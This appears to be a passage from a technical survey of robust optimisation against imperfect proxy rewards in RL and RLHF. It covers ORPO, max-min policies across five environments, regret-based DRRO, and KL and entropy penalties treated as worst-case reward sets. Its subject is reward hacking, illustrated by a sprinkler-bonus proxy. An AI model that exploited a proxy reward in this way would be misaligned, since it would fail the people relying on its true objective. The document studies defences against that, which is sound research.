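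ORPO's objective divided by $c$ is still a valid lower bound for the same set. This follows from writing the proxy as $c$ times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder. The bound is looser than the exact formula. When the correlation is 0.4, it is 0.21 for the third policy, while the exact value is 0.40. The two methods can still lead to similar policies. At that correlation, ORPO's policy would give A, B and C about 32, 41 and 27 per cent of the time, and its exact worst-case value would be 0.36.

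### Five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the methods in five environments, training every policy on the proxy alone.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Assumed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging into traffic | Speed, acceleration and headway, weighted 1, 1 and 0.1 | Same, with commute time in place of speed | 0.3 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Infections, lockdown stage and smoothness of changes, weighted 10, 0.1 and 0.01 | Same, plus political cost, weighted 10 | 0.7 |
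| Insulin dosing | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from blood glucose | 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | 0.4 |
| RLHF | 70-million-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model | 0.4 |

Each correlation was chosen by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the best worst-case return. The worst-case return is calculated from the assumed set, so this search can't measure how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

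The max-min policies were competitive on the true reward and had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, which is unsurprising because max-min training maximises the worst-case return. In a more informative test in the traffic and pandemic environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations, including ones not used in training. Over a wide range of these correlations, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

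The results also depended on how accurately $L$ was estimated. In environments with continuous states, both methods train a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and derive $L$ from its output. In the original ORPO code for the traffic task, the classifier's loss stayed near 1.4, about the same as guessing. Longer training brought it below 0.2. An ORPO policy trained with the better classifier spent less time on behaviour that the reference policy never showed.

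A variant restricts the adversary to rewards that are linear in known features, with non-negative weights. This rules out implausible reward functions, and the adversary's weights show which features the policy is most vulnerable to. The worst weights no longer have a simple closed form, so the algorithm finds three Lagrange multipliers numerically. It first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated under the reference policy, then requires the transformed weights to be non-negative. This differs from requiring the original weights to be non-negative, unless the original features were uncorrelated.

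The linear variant did best against linear adversaries that used the proxy's features. Its performance fell when the adversary could use features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, while the general method's performance barely changed.

### Worst-case regret around the learned reward

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to change what the adversary maximises. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), which minimises worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best policy.

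They start with a set of probability distributions over reward functions. Expected reward depends only on each distribution's mean, so the set reduces to a ball around the learned rewards. In the version they use for training, the adversary may change the rewards of each prompt's responses as long as the absolute changes for that prompt sum to at most $\delta$.

This problem is hard in general, as explained earlier, but easy for this set. For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. To make the policy regret not always giving response $i$, the adversary does best to raise that response's reward by the whole budget, which adds $\delta(1-\pi_i)$ to the regret. The worst-case regret is therefore

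$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

The adversary targets a response that has a high learned reward but that the policy gives too rarely.

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the budget is 1. Always giving the first response has a worst-case regret of 0.8, because the adversary can raise the second response's reward to 1.8. The best policy gives the first response 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, which lowers the worst-case regret to 0.48. The quantity $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ is then 0.4 for both. For the third response it is at most 0, so the policy never gives that response.

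Wang and colleagues call this solution water-filling. The policy adds probability to the responses with the highest levels until those levels fall to a common threshold $t$. Each response below the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\delta$ if its learned reward exceeds $t$ and zero otherwise, and the top response gets the rest. Lowering the threshold moves probability from the top response to worse ones. This helps only while the gaps in learned reward between the top response and the others above the threshold total at most $\delta$.

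The table gives the probabilities of the three responses, in per cent, as the budget grows. The last column is for the policy that instead maximises the worst-case value over the same set, without a baseline.

| Budget $\delta$ | Lowest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| 1 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
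| 2 | 53.3 / 43.3 / 3.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |
| 10 | 37.3 / 35.3 / 27.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |

The set separates across prompts, because each prompt has its own budget. If the policy can choose its responses to each prompt freely, solving each prompt's problem separately solves the whole problem exactly. Errors on different prompts therefore can't cancel. The set does not separate across responses, because they share one budget, and an adversary who uses it all on one response can't change the rewards of the others. This makes the set less pessimistic than a rectangular set that allowed every response's reward to change by $\delta$.

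### The case against worst-case value

For this set, the worst-case value is the expected learned reward minus $\delta$ times the probability of the policy's most common response. The penalty does not depend on that response's learned reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as that of the worst-case-value policy.

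The condition favours their method, but when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is better than either kind of hedging. The theorem therefore shows that using regret reduces the loss from unnecessary caution. It doesn't cover the case where the learned reward ranks a bad response first.

Their bound for worst-case value depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while their bound for regret depends on the difference between the best policy and each policy that could be best under some function in the set. This difference is small when the policies are similar, because what they share cancels. But if one of them relies on responses that the data cover poorly, the regret bound can be larger.

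The comparison also leaves out the baseline responses used in the earlier sections. Suppose the reference policy always gives the second response. With a budget of 1, the adversary can lower the first response's reward from 1 to 0, and the regret policy then earns 0.32 while the reference policy earns 0.8. Minimising regret therefore allows a policy to do worse than the reference policy, which a max-min objective with the reference policy as its baseline rules out, as explained earlier.

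### Training with a regret bonus

Training on the gradient of the worst-case regret adds a bonus of $\delta$ to the reward of the response with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. A language model has too many possible responses to find this response by search, so Wang and colleagues spread the bonus over a sampled group, giving more to responses with high levels. They also let the budget grow with the KL divergence from the initial policy. The rest of the algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

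Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so the algorithm rescales the probabilities within each group to add up to 1, which weakens the link to the theory. Suppose a group contains two responses with equal learned rewards, and the budget is 5, the default for that group size. If the responses are equally likely, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If one is 999 times as likely as the other, neither bonus exceeds about 0.01. Two long responses can easily differ that much in probability, so the formula may add very little in many groups, though a growing budget offsets part of this.

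The experiments used a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters, a small reward model for training and a larger one as a stand-in for the true reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7 per cent of pairs. For each method, the table gives the highest true reward, along with the learned reward and KL divergence at that point. The true reward is given as an improvement over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

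| Method | Peak true reward | Learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

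The full method did best, but the version that gives the whole bonus to one response did worse than plain GRPO. The gain therefore depends on how the algorithm shares the bonus and adjusts the budget, not only on replacing value with regret. Worst-case value did worst. It used the same budget information as the regret method, but a smaller budget might have suited it better, since the table of three responses shows that the same $\delta$ affects it much more strongly.

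Wang and colleagues used the larger reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings, but never to update a policy. To set a budget this way, a developer would need a comparable source of better judgements. The budget would then have some empirical support, but still no confidence level.

### Entropy and KL penalties as reward sets

Optimising against the worst reward in the correlation set amounts to penalising the policy. Conversely, some familiar penalties are equivalent to optimising against the worst reward in a particular set. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) build on earlier work to prove this for KL and entropy penalties. For other convex penalties, they prove only that the penalised objective is a lower bound on the worst-case value.

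For single answers to prompts, the set that matches a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ contains every reward function $r$ that satisfies

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))/\beta}\Big]\ \le\ \epsilon.$$

Let $u=\hat r-r$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers each reward. A standard inequality says that, for each prompt, the policy's average of $u$ is at most $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy plus $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{u/\beta}]$. Averaging over prompts gives

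$$\min_r J(\pi;r)=J(\pi;\hat r)-\beta K(\pi)-\epsilon,$$

where $K(\pi)$ is the average KL divergence. The adversary reaches this minimum with $u=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\epsilon$, so the formula is exact.

In an earlier example, the reference policy gave two responses equally often, and their learned rewards were 2 and 1. Setting $\beta=0.5$ led to a policy that gave the first response 88 per cent of the time. With $\epsilon=0$, the adversary's worst reward function for that policy lowers the first reward by 0.28 and raises the second by 0.72. Both responses are then worth 1.72, so no other policy does better.

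An entropy penalty favours policies that spread their probability widely. The corresponding set of reward functions is defined by a plain sum over all actions instead of an average over the reference policy's responses. The learned reward belongs to this set only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

Liu, Summa and colleagues use these results to study redundancy in reward sets. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor and $\Phi$ any function of the state. In tasks with several steps, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ changes every policy's value by the same amount. This generalises the constant that can be added to the reward without affecting comparisons of responses to the same prompt. They replace each group of equivalent reward functions with one representative, which can make training easier. Across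 eight control tasks and games, the average return of KL-regularised training rose from 1,572 to 2,184. The replacement leaves the best policy unchanged, so the gain comes from better optimisation and not from a different form of pessimism.

### What this means for ordinary KL training

Training with a KL penalty already solves a max-min problem exactly, without an adversary. The penalty acts on the policy's overall probabilities. The size $\epsilon$ of the set only subtracts a constant from the objective, so it does not affect the policy, and $\beta$ alone determines how cautious the policy is.

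However, the set's definition does not use the comparisons, which is the weakness of the KL penalty noted earlier. For one prompt with $\beta=\epsilon=0.1$, an adversary that changes the reward of only one response can lower it by 0.15 if the reference policy gives that response half the time, and by 1.44 if the policy gives it one time in a million. KL training therefore guards against errors on unusual responses, whose rewards are often but not always the uncertain ones.

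The result also doesn't guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. The adversary can add a large constant to every reward, which creates slack in the constraint, and use that slack to greatly lower the reward of one response. The constant raises the policy's own value, which works against the adversary, but it cancels if the objective subtracts the reference policy's value. The worst-case advantage is then minus infinity for any policy that gives some response more often than the reference policy does.

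If we also assume that the learned reward's errors are normally distributed across the reference policy's responses to each prompt, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same inequality guarantees that the true gain over the reference policy is at least the learned gain minus the KL penalty and minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the last term is 2.5, so the learned gain must exceed the KL penalty by more than 2.5 for the bound to guarantee any improvement. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces the term to 0.25 but also keeps the policy much closer to the reference policy.

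When an agent acts over many steps, the constraint averages over the states that its policy visits, so the policy affects which reward functions the adversary may choose. The formula still gives the exact worst case for each policy, but the set differs between policies. The max-min guarantee assumed one fixed set that contains the true reward, so it doesn't automatically apply here.
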